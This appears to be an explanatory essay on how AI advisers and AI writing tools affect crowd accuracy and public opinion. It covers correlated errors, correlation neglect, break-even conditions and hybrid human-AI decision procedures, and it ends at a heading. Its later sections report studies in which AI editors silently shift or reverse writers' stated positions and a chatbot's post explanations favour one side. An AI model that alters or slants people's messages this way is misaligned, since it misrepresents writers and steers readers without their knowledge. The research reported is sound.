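Someone who asks several AIs can see their answers, but usually can't see whether their errors are correlated. Sasahara and colleagues show that independent advisers usually disagree once there are enough of them, even when their majority is almost certain to be right, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the advisers are unreliable.

A panel counts as split if at least two advisers are on each side. Suppose 20 independent advisers answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 90% chance of being right. All 20 are right 12% of the time, and exactly 19 are right 27% of the time. Panels with zero or one right answer almost never occur, so the panel splits about 61% of the time. Across all panels, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time.

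As a panel grows, the chance of a split and the chance of a correct majority both approach 100%, and which gets there faster depends on the advisers' accuracy, p. Each additional adviser eventually multiplies the chance of not seeing a split by about p, and the chance of a wrong majority by about 2√(p(1 − p)). The two rates are equal when:

p = 2√(p(1 − p)), so p² = 4p(1 − p), and p = 0.8

If advisers are at least 80% accurate, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. Below 80%, a split becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough. This first happens with 6 advisers at 60% accuracy, 14 at 70% and 32 at 75%. At 70%, a panel of 14 splits about 95% of the time and has a correct majority about 94% of the time. The two often occur together because most split panels still have a correct majority.

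Advisers below the 80% boundary can still be useful, since adding independent advisers with 70% accuracy makes the majority more reliable. After the vote, the probability that the majority is right depends on its margin. If 14 such advisers split 8 to 6, that probability is 84.5%, which is lower than the 94% expected before the vote but higher than the 70% for a single adviser.

### When agreement is a warning

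If independent advisers usually disagree, a large panel that always agrees probably isn't independent, unless the questions are easy. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisers, each 70% accurate, whose answers depended partly on a shared hidden factor. When the variables underlying their answers had a correlation of 0.5, the panel split only 63% of the time instead of 95%. All 14 were wrong on about one question in 66, compared with one in 20 million for independent advisers.

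When AI advisers may share a source, a divided panel can be more trustworthy than a unanimous one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all 14 advisers are repeating one source, which is right 70% of the time. Otherwise they are independent, and each is right 70% of the time. Independent advisers would all be right only 0.7% of the time, so a unanimous panel is probably repeating the source, and its answer is right only about 72% of the time. A 12-to-2 split shows that the advisers aren't all repeating one source, and the majority is then right about 99.98% of the time.

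Real panels don't seem to be this extreme. In Kohli's main dataset, the nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. When any judge disagreed, the panel's answer was wrong 37% of the time. Unanimous answers were therefore more likely to be right, but unanimity was much weaker evidence than nine independent votes would be. The true error rate might be lower than 9.1%, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, and that view could sometimes be wrong.

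### How people use several AI advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond to a panel of AI advisers. The 348 participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want a second date. They answered each question, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each 70% accurate, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

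Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and the median participant's accuracy rose from about 64% to 68% on the dating task. Panel size did not significantly affect predictions about reoffending, and five advisers did not improve accuracy further on any task. When five advisers split 3 to 2, reading their advice did not significantly improve people's answers.

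Unanimous panels were especially persuasive. The table shows what people did on the income task when they initially disagreed with a panel of three.

| Participant's response | Unanimous panel | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer when the majority was right | 90% | 46% |
| Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong | 21% | 60% |

People were more likely to accept a unanimous panel's advice than a divided one's, both when it corrected them and when it was wrong. When they initially disagreed with the panel, they ended up right slightly more often if it was unanimous (57%) than if it was divided (51%), so following it was not irrational here. But unanimous and divided advice came on different questions, so unanimity may not explain the whole difference.

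The advisers all came from the same type of model and learned from the same 500 cases, but Tsuchiya and Baba didn't vary how correlated the advisers' errors were. Their experiment therefore can't show whether people would trust a panel less if they knew its members made the same mistakes. Other experiments suggest that people often wouldn't. Sasahara and colleagues cite work by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. They also cite earlier work by Enke and Zimmermann on this error, known as correlation neglect.

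Suppose someone estimates a quantity at 100, and three chatbots all estimate it at 130. Each chatbot is as reliable as the person, and the chatbots' errors have a correlation of 0.77 with each other but are independent of the person's. If the person treats all four estimates as independent, the chatbots get 75% of the weight and the new estimate is 122.5. But the three chatbots together provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent sources, so they should get about 54% of the weight, for an estimate of 116.2. Ignoring the correlation, an error called correlation neglect, gives the chatbots more influence without making any of them more persuasive. AI accounts that pose as separate people exploit the same error.

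## When a shared source makes the crowd more or less accurate

When thousands of people take advice from the same accurate AI, their own estimates typically get better, but their combined estimate can get worse.

### Better individuals, worse crowd

Suppose 10,000 people estimate a quantity. Their errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 20. Everyone then consults the same AI and gives its answer a weight of 0.3. Across many questions, the AI's errors also average zero, with a standard deviation of 10, and are unrelated to people's errors.

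A person's typical error falls from 20 to 14.3:

√(0.7² × 20² + 0.3² × 10²) = √205 ≈ 14.3

Before anyone consulted the AI, the crowd's average was typically off by 20/√10,000 = 0.2. Afterwards it is typically off by 3:

√(0.7² × 0.2² + 0.3² × 10²) = √9.02 ≈ 3.0

Averaging had already removed almost all of the personal errors, so shrinking them barely improves the crowd's average. The AI adds a new error that everyone shares. If the AI is 10 too high on one question, it pulls all 10,000 people's estimates up, and their average ends up about 3 too high. The AI will be too low on other questions, but that doesn't correct the average on this one.

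None of these people relies on the AI too much for their own accuracy. Each would do best to give it a weight of 0.8, which would cut their typical error to 8.9. If they all used that weight, the crowd's average would typically be off by 8. The best weight for the crowd's average is only 0.0004. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, an INSEAD working paper, describes this as a structural problem. Because the advice is valuable to each forecaster, the AI's opinion can count for too much when someone averages their forecasts.

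Less accurate advice can be better for the crowd if it comes from many separate advisers. Suppose each person instead gave a weight of 0.3 to a different human adviser, and the advisers' errors were independent with a standard deviation of 30. A person's typical error would be 16.6, worse than with the AI, but the crowd's average would be off by about 0.17. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* reports a similar result from simulations: when an algorithm's advice was strongly biased, noisy human advice could lead to fewer wrong decisions across the population.

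*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) tested for this kind of crowd loss. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea the following month. One group used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow good forecasting practice, a second used the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and a control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Compared with the control group, individual errors were 24% smaller in the first group and 28% smaller in the second. The groups' median forecasts showed no clear harm, and the second group's medians were the most accurate.

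That odd result came largely from a question about Bitcoin's computing power. The table shows the average errors for the other five questions on the study's standardized scale.

| Assistant | Individual error | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts (control) | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good forecasting practice | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident, neglects base rates | 0.47 | 0.28 |

On these questions, the bad assistant made individuals more accurate but their crowd less accurate, while the good one made both more accurate. The evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just five questions and the researchers dropped a sixth question after seeing the results. Both assistants also used a model from 2023, and a current one would probably give better forecasts.

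### The break-even condition

Now suppose that everyone in the crowd of 10,000 also starts 10 too high. The same AI, with the same weight, reduces the crowd's typical error from 10 to about 7.6. The AI still contributes a typical error of 3, but its advice also removes 30% of the shared error, which averaging can't reduce.

To find where the gain begins, write C for the crowd's mean squared error before it hears the AI, M for the AI's mean squared error, and b for the AI weight. If the AI's errors average zero and are unrelated to the crowd's, the crowd's new mean squared error is:

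(1 − b)²C + b²M

The AI helps if this is less than C, which requires b²M < [1 − (1 − b)²]C. The expression in square brackets equals b(2 − b), so dividing both sides by b gives:

bM < (2 − b)C

With no shared bias, C is 0.04. The left side is 0.3 × 100 = 30 and the right side is 1.7 × 0.04, or about 0.07, so the AI makes the crowd less accurate. With a shared bias of 10, C is 100.04. The left side is still 30, but the right side rises to about 170, so the AI makes the crowd more accurate.

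| Shared bias of the crowd | Crowd's typical error before | Crowd's typical error after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 14.3 |

The two effects balance at a shared bias of about 4.2. At a weight of 0.3, the AI can make the crowd more accurate even if its own typical error is up to 2.4 times the crowd's. But a large unbiased crowd is so accurate that this limit is still hard to meet. For 10,000 people, the AI's typical error would have to be below 0.5.

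Small groups benefit more easily because averaging removes less of their members' individual error. With no shared bias, a group of up to 22 people would gain accuracy from this AI and a larger one would lose it. Advice that helps a family or a committee could therefore make a national poll less accurate.

Rearranged, the condition also limits the AI's weight, b, to less than 2C/(C + M). The best weight is half that limit, or about 0.5 for the crowd with a bias of 10. However, choosing the weight requires some idea of how biased the crowd is, which people usually learn only from past questions whose answers they now know.

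### An AI that shares the crowd's bias

The condition fails if the AI makes the same mistake as the crowd. Suppose the AI is always exactly 10 too high, like the crowd. Its mean squared error is still 100, so the condition appears to hold, but the average stays 10 too high because everyone moves towards a number that is also 10 too high.

If the AI also has its own random error with a standard deviation of 10, the crowd's typical error rises from 10 to 10.4. Individuals still appear to benefit, because the AI lacks their personal errors, and their typical error falls from 22.4 to 17.5. This AI would therefore pass an evaluation that measured only individual accuracy.

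The full condition therefore needs another term. Let K be the average product of the crowd's error and the AI's error, which is positive when they tend to be wrong in the same direction. The AI helps if:

bM + 2(1 − b)K < (2 − b)C

With the inherited bias and the extra random error, M is 200 and K is 100. The left side is 60 + 140 = 200, which exceeds 170.

An AI that inherited only part of the bias could still help. In this example, the crowd becomes more accurate as long as the AI's bias is less than about 85% of the crowd's. An AI with the opposite bias, 10 too low on average, would help most, cutting the crowd's typical error to 5, because its bias would offset some of the crowd's. An unbiased AI would still be better for someone who used its answers directly. *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* applies a related idea to people, by encouraging wrong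 but divergent opinions to reduce the error of their average.

Language models may have learned people's biases from their training text, as Spiro suggested on weak evidence, and a second chatbot may well have the same biases. An AI is most likely to correct a crowd when it draws on evidence that most people haven't seen, such as official statistics, rather than on what people commonly say.

### What happens when people see each other's answers

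Researchers studied shared influence in human groups well before chatbots. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues had 144 students in groups of 12 answer questions about geography and crime in Switzerland. Everyone answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing, depending on the question. Students earned money for accurate answers but not for agreeing with the group.

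Seeing other people's answers made students' estimates much more alike and made the students more confident, but barely changed the group's error. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. Enclosing it took roughly one more estimate on each side of the middle than in groups that saw no one else's answers. A government consulting experts who had seen each other's answers would find them confident and in close agreement, and might not realize that the group was no more accurate than before.

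This is weaker evidence against social influence than the paper's title suggests. The group's error didn't rise, and it fell slightly when people saw the average. Since the estimates also grew more alike, the crowd-error identity implies that the students' individual estimates became more accurate on average. But the group lost much of the disagreement that an outsider could have used to judge how uncertain it was.

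The slight improvement was partly an accident of which average the researchers showed the students. The students' median estimate of the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006 was 170, and the true number was 198. A few huge guesses raised the arithmetic mean to 838. Lorenz and colleagues showed students this mean but measured the group's error with the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to huge guesses and came to 174. The arithmetic mean was further from the truth than most students' own estimates, but it pulled the group's estimate up, toward the true number.

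*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) compared groups of 40 people in two kinds of network. Participants estimated, for example, how many candies were in a jar or what percentage of a crowd was wearing hats. They then twice saw the average answer of their neighbours in the network and revised their own. In the decentralized network, everyone had four neighbours. In the centralized network, one randomly chosen person was the hub, and the other 39 saw only the hub's answer. The table gives the error of the group's average in standard deviations of people's first answers.

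| Group | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralized | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralized, hub pulls towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralized, hub pulls away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The average answer in decentralized groups became more accurate in 12 of 13 trials. It would not have changed if everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards their neighbours' average. It improved because less accurate people revised more, even when they were no further from their neighbours' average than others. This gave more accurate people more influence without anyone having to identify them. In the quiz experiments described earlier, people with some prior knowledge also resisted an AI's persuasion more.

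Whether centralized groups became more accurate depended on their hub, which pulled towards the truth on 30 of 57 estimates, about as often as expected by chance. A hub could help even when it was less accurate than the group's average. For example, if the truth is 100 and the group's average is 110, a hub at 85 is further off, but giving it a weight of 0.3 brings the average to 102.5.

Unlike these hubs, a capable AI may be more accurate than most people on many questions. The groups couldn't have picked a reliably better hub, because people who did well on one question were hardly more likely to do well on another. But the hubs saw the average of everyone else's answers, and their own typical error fell from 0.98 to 0.78 standard deviations. A chatbot that talks to each user separately doesn't usually get that correction.

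The people's first answers suggest that real crowds can be quite biased. An unbiased group of 40 would typically miss by less than 0.2 standard deviations, but these groups missed by about 0.7. In the example with 10,000 people, that would be a shared error of around 14, far above the break-even point of 4.2. For crowds like these, whether the AI has the same bias probably matters more than whether it has some independent error. Skilled forecasters may be less biased than people guessing from pictures, so a common adviser could reduce their accuracy more.

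### When central influence helps

Almaatouq and colleagues tried to explain why social influence helped in some studies and hurt in others. They reanalysed four experiments in which 2,885 people in 99 groups worked on 54 estimation tasks. For each task, they measured whether people's first answers were closer to a bell curve or to a log-normal distribution, which has a heavy tail because a few guesses are far larger than the rest.

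Decentralized groups ended up with smaller errors when the first answers fitted a bell curve better than a heavy-tailed distribution. For most tasks the heavy-tailed distribution fitted better, and in those tasks centralized groups ended up with smaller errors. In the model, a few enormous guesses can dominate an average that weights everyone equally. A randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one of those guesses, so giving that person extra weight usually brings the average closer to the truth.

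Suppose the truth is 1,000, and 90 people guess 800 while ten guess 12,000. The average guess is 1,920. If one randomly chosen person gets a weight of one third and the group's average gets the rest, the estimate falls to about 1,547 if that person guessed 800 (a 90% chance) and rises to 5,280 if they guessed 12,000 (a 10% chance). The estimate usually becomes more accurate, but its average absolute error is still 920 and its average squared error is higher.

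Almaatouq and colleagues' theoretical result concerns how often the centralized estimate is closer to the truth, and they caution that other measures can give different answers. A randomly chosen member has the crowd's bias on average, so neither that person nor the AI that inherited the crowd's bias can reduce the expected squared error. In the experiments, however, centralization also reduced the size of the errors on heavy-tailed tasks, perhaps because people with wild guesses revised more than others, as in the experiment by Becker and colleagues.

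An AI that rarely makes wild guesses could provide this benefit with less risk. If it estimated 1,300 in the example and everyone gave its estimate a weight of 0.3, the average would fall from 1,920 to 1,734. But anyone who can collect the guesses can simply take the median, which is 800, only 200 from the truth, and requires no one to influence anyone else. Heavy tails are therefore a better argument for central influence when the result depends on the average and nobody can use the median instead, as with total spending.

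These results limit the case for decentralization. The theorem that a large society reaches the truth when no one keeps a fixed share of the influence assumes that people start out right on average. Without that assumption, a society with equal influence can settle more reliably on the wrong number as it grows. Decentralization protects a crowd from the mistakes of one powerful source, but the crowd may need such a source to correct a mistake that nearly all its members make. Almaatouq and colleagues conclude that no single structure of influence is best for every task.

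### Combining judgments made separately

A group that combines its judgments formally can use an AI's information without letting it influence everyone first, by collecting people's answers before they see the AI's and then deciding how much weight to give the AI's answer. In the unbiased crowd of 10,000, the average of people's answers is typically off by only 0.2, so the organizer could give the AI almost no weight. In the crowd with a bias of 10, the organizer could give it a weight of about one half.

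*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version for yes-or-no decisions. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. If a second person breaks the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagree, the final answer is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI alone and 78.4% for a majority of three people. The first person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases, and the second person correctly sides with the first person in another 9.8% and with the AI in another 16.8%. This procedure needs an average of 1.38 people per case, while a three-person vote that stops once two people agree needs 2.42.

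The procedure overrules the AI only when two people independently reject its answer. In this example, two people who agree are right 84.5% of the time, so letting them overrule the AI raises accuracy only if the AI is right less often than that. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the procedure would lower accuracy to 86.8%.

This limit showed up when Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing sets of human and AI judgments, on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical events and whether defendants would be rearrested. The procedure was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six sets. As models improve, organizations may have to justify the human part of the procedure more by accountability than by accuracy.

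A second paper, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compares the procedure with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. It used ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. Keeping the judgments separate was more accurate on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The table shows what happened when the AI disagreed with the first person.

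| When the AI disagreed | Person who saw the AI's advice | Second person who judged separately |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: share who sided with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: share who rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice usually kept their own answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. This protected them from bad advice but also made them miss a lot of good advice. The separate procedure accepted more of the AI's wrong answers, but it was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. On a subject where the AI was usually wrong, people who kept their own answers would do better.

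The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from independence. The separate procedure consulted a second person in roughly 20% to 49% of cases, while the person who received advice decided alone, so some of the 4.45-point gain may come from having another person's judgment. Participants did better with AI advice than in the separate procedure when the second person performed poorly. When people were barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, some forms of AI advice with explanations also did better than the separate procedure.

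Independence has a more basic drawback. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) points out that having people commit to an answer first can preserve an additional signal, but early advice can supply knowledge they lack. In the first example, without the AI, each person's typical error would be 20 instead of 14.3. This matters if people have to act on their own estimates, as patients and voters usually do. An organizer can reduce this drawback by collecting first answers and then sharing the AI's answer or, better still if the crowd is unbiased, the crowd's average.

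A shared source's effect also depends on what it shows people. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed 1,894 human forecasters in 281 teams. Teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams, but forecasters who had received the same training shared no extra errors. This suggests that an AI may pose less risk to the crowd's accuracy if it teaches people how to estimate than if it gives them an estimate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), combined ratings from AI and unassisted people were more accurate than AI ratings alone. Showing people the AI's search results and selected evidence improved the combination further, while most other forms of assistance didn't make people more accurate.

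AI systems can also lose information by seeing people's answers first. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) gave two language models the median forecast of a human crowd, which made the models' forecasts 17% to 28% more accurate. But averaging the human and machine forecasts improved accuracy even more.

After people have seen an AI's answer, an organizer who recorded their initial forecasts can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* proposes moving the average of the assisted forecasts towards or away from the average of the initial ones. If a crowd's average rose from 100 to 103 after an AI answered 110, the organizer could move the result back towards 100 if the initial forecasts were probably unbiased, or further towards 110 if they were probably too low. In three laboratory experiments, this method was at least as accurate as the assisted crowd,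 the unassisted crowd and the AI alone.

Hospitals and forecasting panels can keep such records, but nobody is in charge of collecting the public's first answers. People who ask a chatbot whether a vaccine is safe rarely write down what they thought beforehand. A later poll records only what they think after asking, so a pollster can't tell how much of the agreement came from separate evidence and how much from the same chatbot.

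## AI that rewrites or explains what people say to each other

An AI can also shift the opinions of people who never ask it for advice, by changing the messages they read. If one AI polishes millions of posts and tends to move them in the same direction, readers get a skewed picture of what other people think. For more than two years, until 2026, LinkedIn offered a button that used AI to polish users' posts.

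### What editing does to a post

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models from five families to improve human-written posts on contested topics while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. In a second task, the models turned one-sentence arguments into posts. Together, the two tasks covered 13 topics.

Five automated classifiers scored the opinion in each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its wording with texts that people had labelled. The bias of an edit is the score after editing minus the score before. The sample had equal numbers of posts from each side, so edits that strengthened every view equally would cancel out.

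These changes didn't cancel out. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, made posts more favourable to five of the six topics in the first task and less favourable to the sixth, atheism. Other models mostly shifted posts in the same directions, perhaps because the models were trained on much the same internet text.

Some edits reversed a post's apparent stance. Tsirtsis and colleagues counted these separately and left them out of their main analysis because a writer would probably reject them. The table compares Gemma with GPT-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model they tested.

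| Topic | Gemma: against → for | Gemma: for → against | GPT-5.6-luna: against → for | GPT-5.6-luna: for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

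GPT-5.6-luna reversed far fewer posts on most topics, but its reversals usually leaned the same way as Gemma's.

The scores are an imperfect measure of opinion because they reflect the classifiers' confidence that a post is in favour. One writer joked that wanting a better world apparently made her ugly, and added a feminist hashtag. A model replaced the sarcasm with a proud declaration, and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97. The writer's view was presumably the same in both versions, but the second was easier to classify. Tone could also explain some of the bias. Gemma's edits favoured both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which looks more like a tendency towards positive wording than a political leaning.

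Tone probably isn't the whole explanation. Telling Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views moved the measured bias in the expected direction, so the scores do respond to political content. Some rewrites also clearly reversed the original position. For example, a Llama model turned a post calling abortion murder into one with a pro-choice hashtag.

A model's stated opinion doesn't reliably predict how it will edit other people's posts. Across models and topics, the correlation between the two was only 0.41. On atheism, the models wrote favourable statements when asked directly but tended to shift people's posts against it.

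In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found a common direction by a different method. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and revised after expert feedback. Three models then revised the original drafts using the same feedback. The students' revisions changed the meaning a little, in varied directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and in a shared direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One grammar edit changed a statement that the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks into a statement that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. However, the measure of meaning is also affected by style, so a shared direction doesn't always mean a shared opinion.

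### An extra neighbour that nobody sees

Tsirtsis and colleagues add editing to anchored averaging. If the sender's opinion is x, the reader perceives:

mx + (1 − m)v

Here m is the share of the sender's opinion that remains after the edit, and v is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion that editing leaves unchanged. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 100, with m = 0.8 and v = 70. A post by someone at 40 then reads as if it came from someone at 46, and one by someone at 90 reads as if it came from someone at 86.

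Each person's updated opinion is now:

xᵢ(t+1) = λxᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ [mxⱼ(t) + (1 − m)v]

With an anchor weight of λ = 0.1, Bob's updated opinion is 10% his original opinion, 72% what other people really think, and 18% the AI's neutral point. Bob would reach the same opinion if he had an extra neighbour who always said 70 and got 18% of his attention. Editing therefore works like a fixed source with an AI weight of b = (1 − λ)(1 − m).

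In practice, though, it is harder for Bob to discount an editor he doesn't know about than to stop consulting a chatbot he distrusts, because the editor's 18% is part of the weight he gives his friends.

Since the rule is the same as for a fixed source, the population's average moves a share b/(λ + b) of the way from its starting point to v. A single round of editing moves the average message a share 1 − m of the way, which Tsirtsis and colleagues call the one-off bias. Dividing the first share by the second gives the amplification factor:

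(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

This assumes that the AI edits every message and that everyone has the same anchor weight. It also assumes balanced influence, meaning that each person receives as much total attention as they give. Friends who give each other equal weight meet this condition.

A population starts at an average opinion of 40, with λ = 0.1. In the first round, editing raises the average message people hear to 46, and their own average rises to 45.4. In the second round, editing raises their messages from 45.4 to 50.3, and their own average rises to 49.3. Later edits push opinions that earlier edits have already moved, until the average settles at 59.3. The final shift is 19.3 points, about 3.2 times the 6 points added by the first edit.

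| Anchor weight λ | Share surviving the edit, m | One-off bias, in points | Final shift, in points | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 6 | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 6 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 7.6 |

At λ = 0.5 the network damps the bias, because people give messages only half the weight and keep drawing on their original opinions. With m = 0.8, the network amplifies the bias only if the anchor weight is below about 0.44.

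In the last row, lighter editing has a higher amplification factor but causes a smaller shift. Heavy editing soon brings people close to v, leaving little to change, while the pressure from light editing stays nearly constant for longer. An edit that looks negligible when tested on single posts could therefore matter more than the test suggests.

On factual questions, this kind of editing could correct a crowd's shared bias or add to it. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested mostly matters of attitude, so their results can't show which is more common.

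### Simulations on a Twitter network

In reality, not everyone uses an AI editor, and edits don't follow a straight line. Tsirtsis and colleagues allowed for both in simulations on a network of 81,306 Twitter users. They fitted curves to Gemma's actual edits and applied them to every post by a randomly chosen group of users.

With 60% of users in that group, the long-run average moved in the direction of the editor's bias, and it moved further when people had weaker anchors. The largest shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

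The 8.9 figure is the maximum over many combinations of anchor weights and starting opinions. With the anchor weight of 0.3 that the researchers used in their main examples, the straight-line formula can't give a factor above 2.3, however light the editing. Even a high factor can produce a small shift if the one-off bias is small. For example, a half-point bias multiplied by 8.9 is still less than 5 points. The simulations show that amplification doesn't depend on the formula's simplifying assumptions. But they assume anchored averaging and treat the classifiers' scores as opinions, so they don't show how far real users' opinions would move.

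### Explaining a post instead of editing it

Readers on X can press "Explain this post" to get background from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from its published instructions and ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Each run produced three claims, and they used GPT-5.4 to classify all 1,170 claims by which side they supported.

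Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Of its claims about pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated claims about the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

They then removed each of the feature's four guidelines in turn. One was that Grok should offer insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it widened the gap in support by 20 points, and without it neither that gap nor the smaller gap in opposition was statistically significant. This is good evidence that a platform can change the direction of an AI's influence by changing one sentence of its instructions. Gemma's edits, by contrast, had made posts more favourable to abortion.

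The audit covers one topic and a small set of posts from 2016. It didn't check whether the claims were true, so it can't show whether a more balanced set would have been more accurate. Readers of an explanation can also see the original post, so they may notice a slant that an edited post would hide.

### Whether writers accept the edits

Tsirtsis and colleagues used no human writers or readers, so their results don't show whether people would publish the edited posts. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. One of three models then wrote its own version from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the writer could edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

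Writers changed the AI's version only 23% of the time, usually slightly. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in 16%. Saving effort can't explain this preference, because they had already written their own paragraphs. In a follow-up with 669 writers, warnings that AI tends to make opinions look more extreme had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred its text.

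Rejecting some of the AI's edits reduces the shift in the average opinion, but by a smaller percentage than the share of edits rejected. In the example with λ = 0.1 and m = 0.8, suppose people publish the AI's version 63% of the time, regardless of their opinions. The average settles at 55.9 instead of 59.3, so rejecting 37% of the edits reduces the shift by about 17%. If AI edited 10% of messages, the average would still rise from 40 to 44.6.

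Developers could reduce the distortion, but they might lose users. Telling the models to preserve the writer's stance had no clear effect. Generating several versions and choosing the one with the least distortion, as predicted by a second system, cut the added extremity by 55%. But writers then preferred the AI's text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, partly, it seems, because the chosen versions also sounded less confident and clear.

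### Whether readers change their minds

Röttger and colleagues also had 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. When writers used AI, they seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident to readers on a 100-point scale. Readers' impressions also matched the writers' descriptions of themselves less closely. So AI changes the opinions that readers perceive, not only the scores that classifiers give.

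But this study measured how extreme messages were, not whether they moved towards one side. If AI pushed everyone 4.5 points away from the middle, the average message in an evenly split population wouldn't change. In a population split 60 to 40, the average would move 0.9 points towards the majority. The straight-line model can't represent this pattern, because in that model AI always moves messages towards v.

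Heavy AI use can instead make people's writing more neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 Americans write about whether money leads to happiness, with or without a chatbot. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among people who had the chatbot generate much of their text than among people who wrote alone. An AI may state a writer's opinion more firmly if the request includes it, but give a balanced answer if the request is only a question. If so, the effect on public debate would depend on how much of their own opinion people put into their requests.

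AI's changes to a message can also change readers' beliefs. In another experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further towards the paragraph's position than human-written ones did. The difference was 2.9 points where AI had changed readers' impressions most, and undetectable where it had changed them least.

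This supplies part of the step that Tsirtsis and colleagues left out, but Röttger and colleagues didn't randomly assign the amount of distortion. AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so some of the extra persuasion probably came from better writing. Better writing would affect the model differently, by increasing the weight that readers give to messages. That would reduce the pull of readers' anchors and make amplification stronger.

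Readers might give a message less weight if they knew AI had helped write it. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a study of 261 people, disclosing AI help generally made writers seem less trustworthy and competent. Giving these messages less weight would weaken the AI's influence, but it would also lead readers to discount what the writer really thinks.

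An AI can edit people's messages without shifting their opinions. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) paired 1,574 people for online chats with someone who disagreed with them about gun policy. In some chats, GPT-3 suggested more polite or understanding ways for one person to phrase their messages, and people accepted about two thirds of the suggestions. The conversations improved, especially for the partner who didn't get suggestions, and views on gun policy didn't change.

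This shows that people can use AI to improve the tone of an argument without changing anyone's position. It is weaker evidence that the edits preserved opinions exactly, because the researchers checked what topics the messages covered but not how strongly each one took a side. The chats also averaged only 12 messages, so a small bias would have had little time to build up.

### When the writer's own opinion moves

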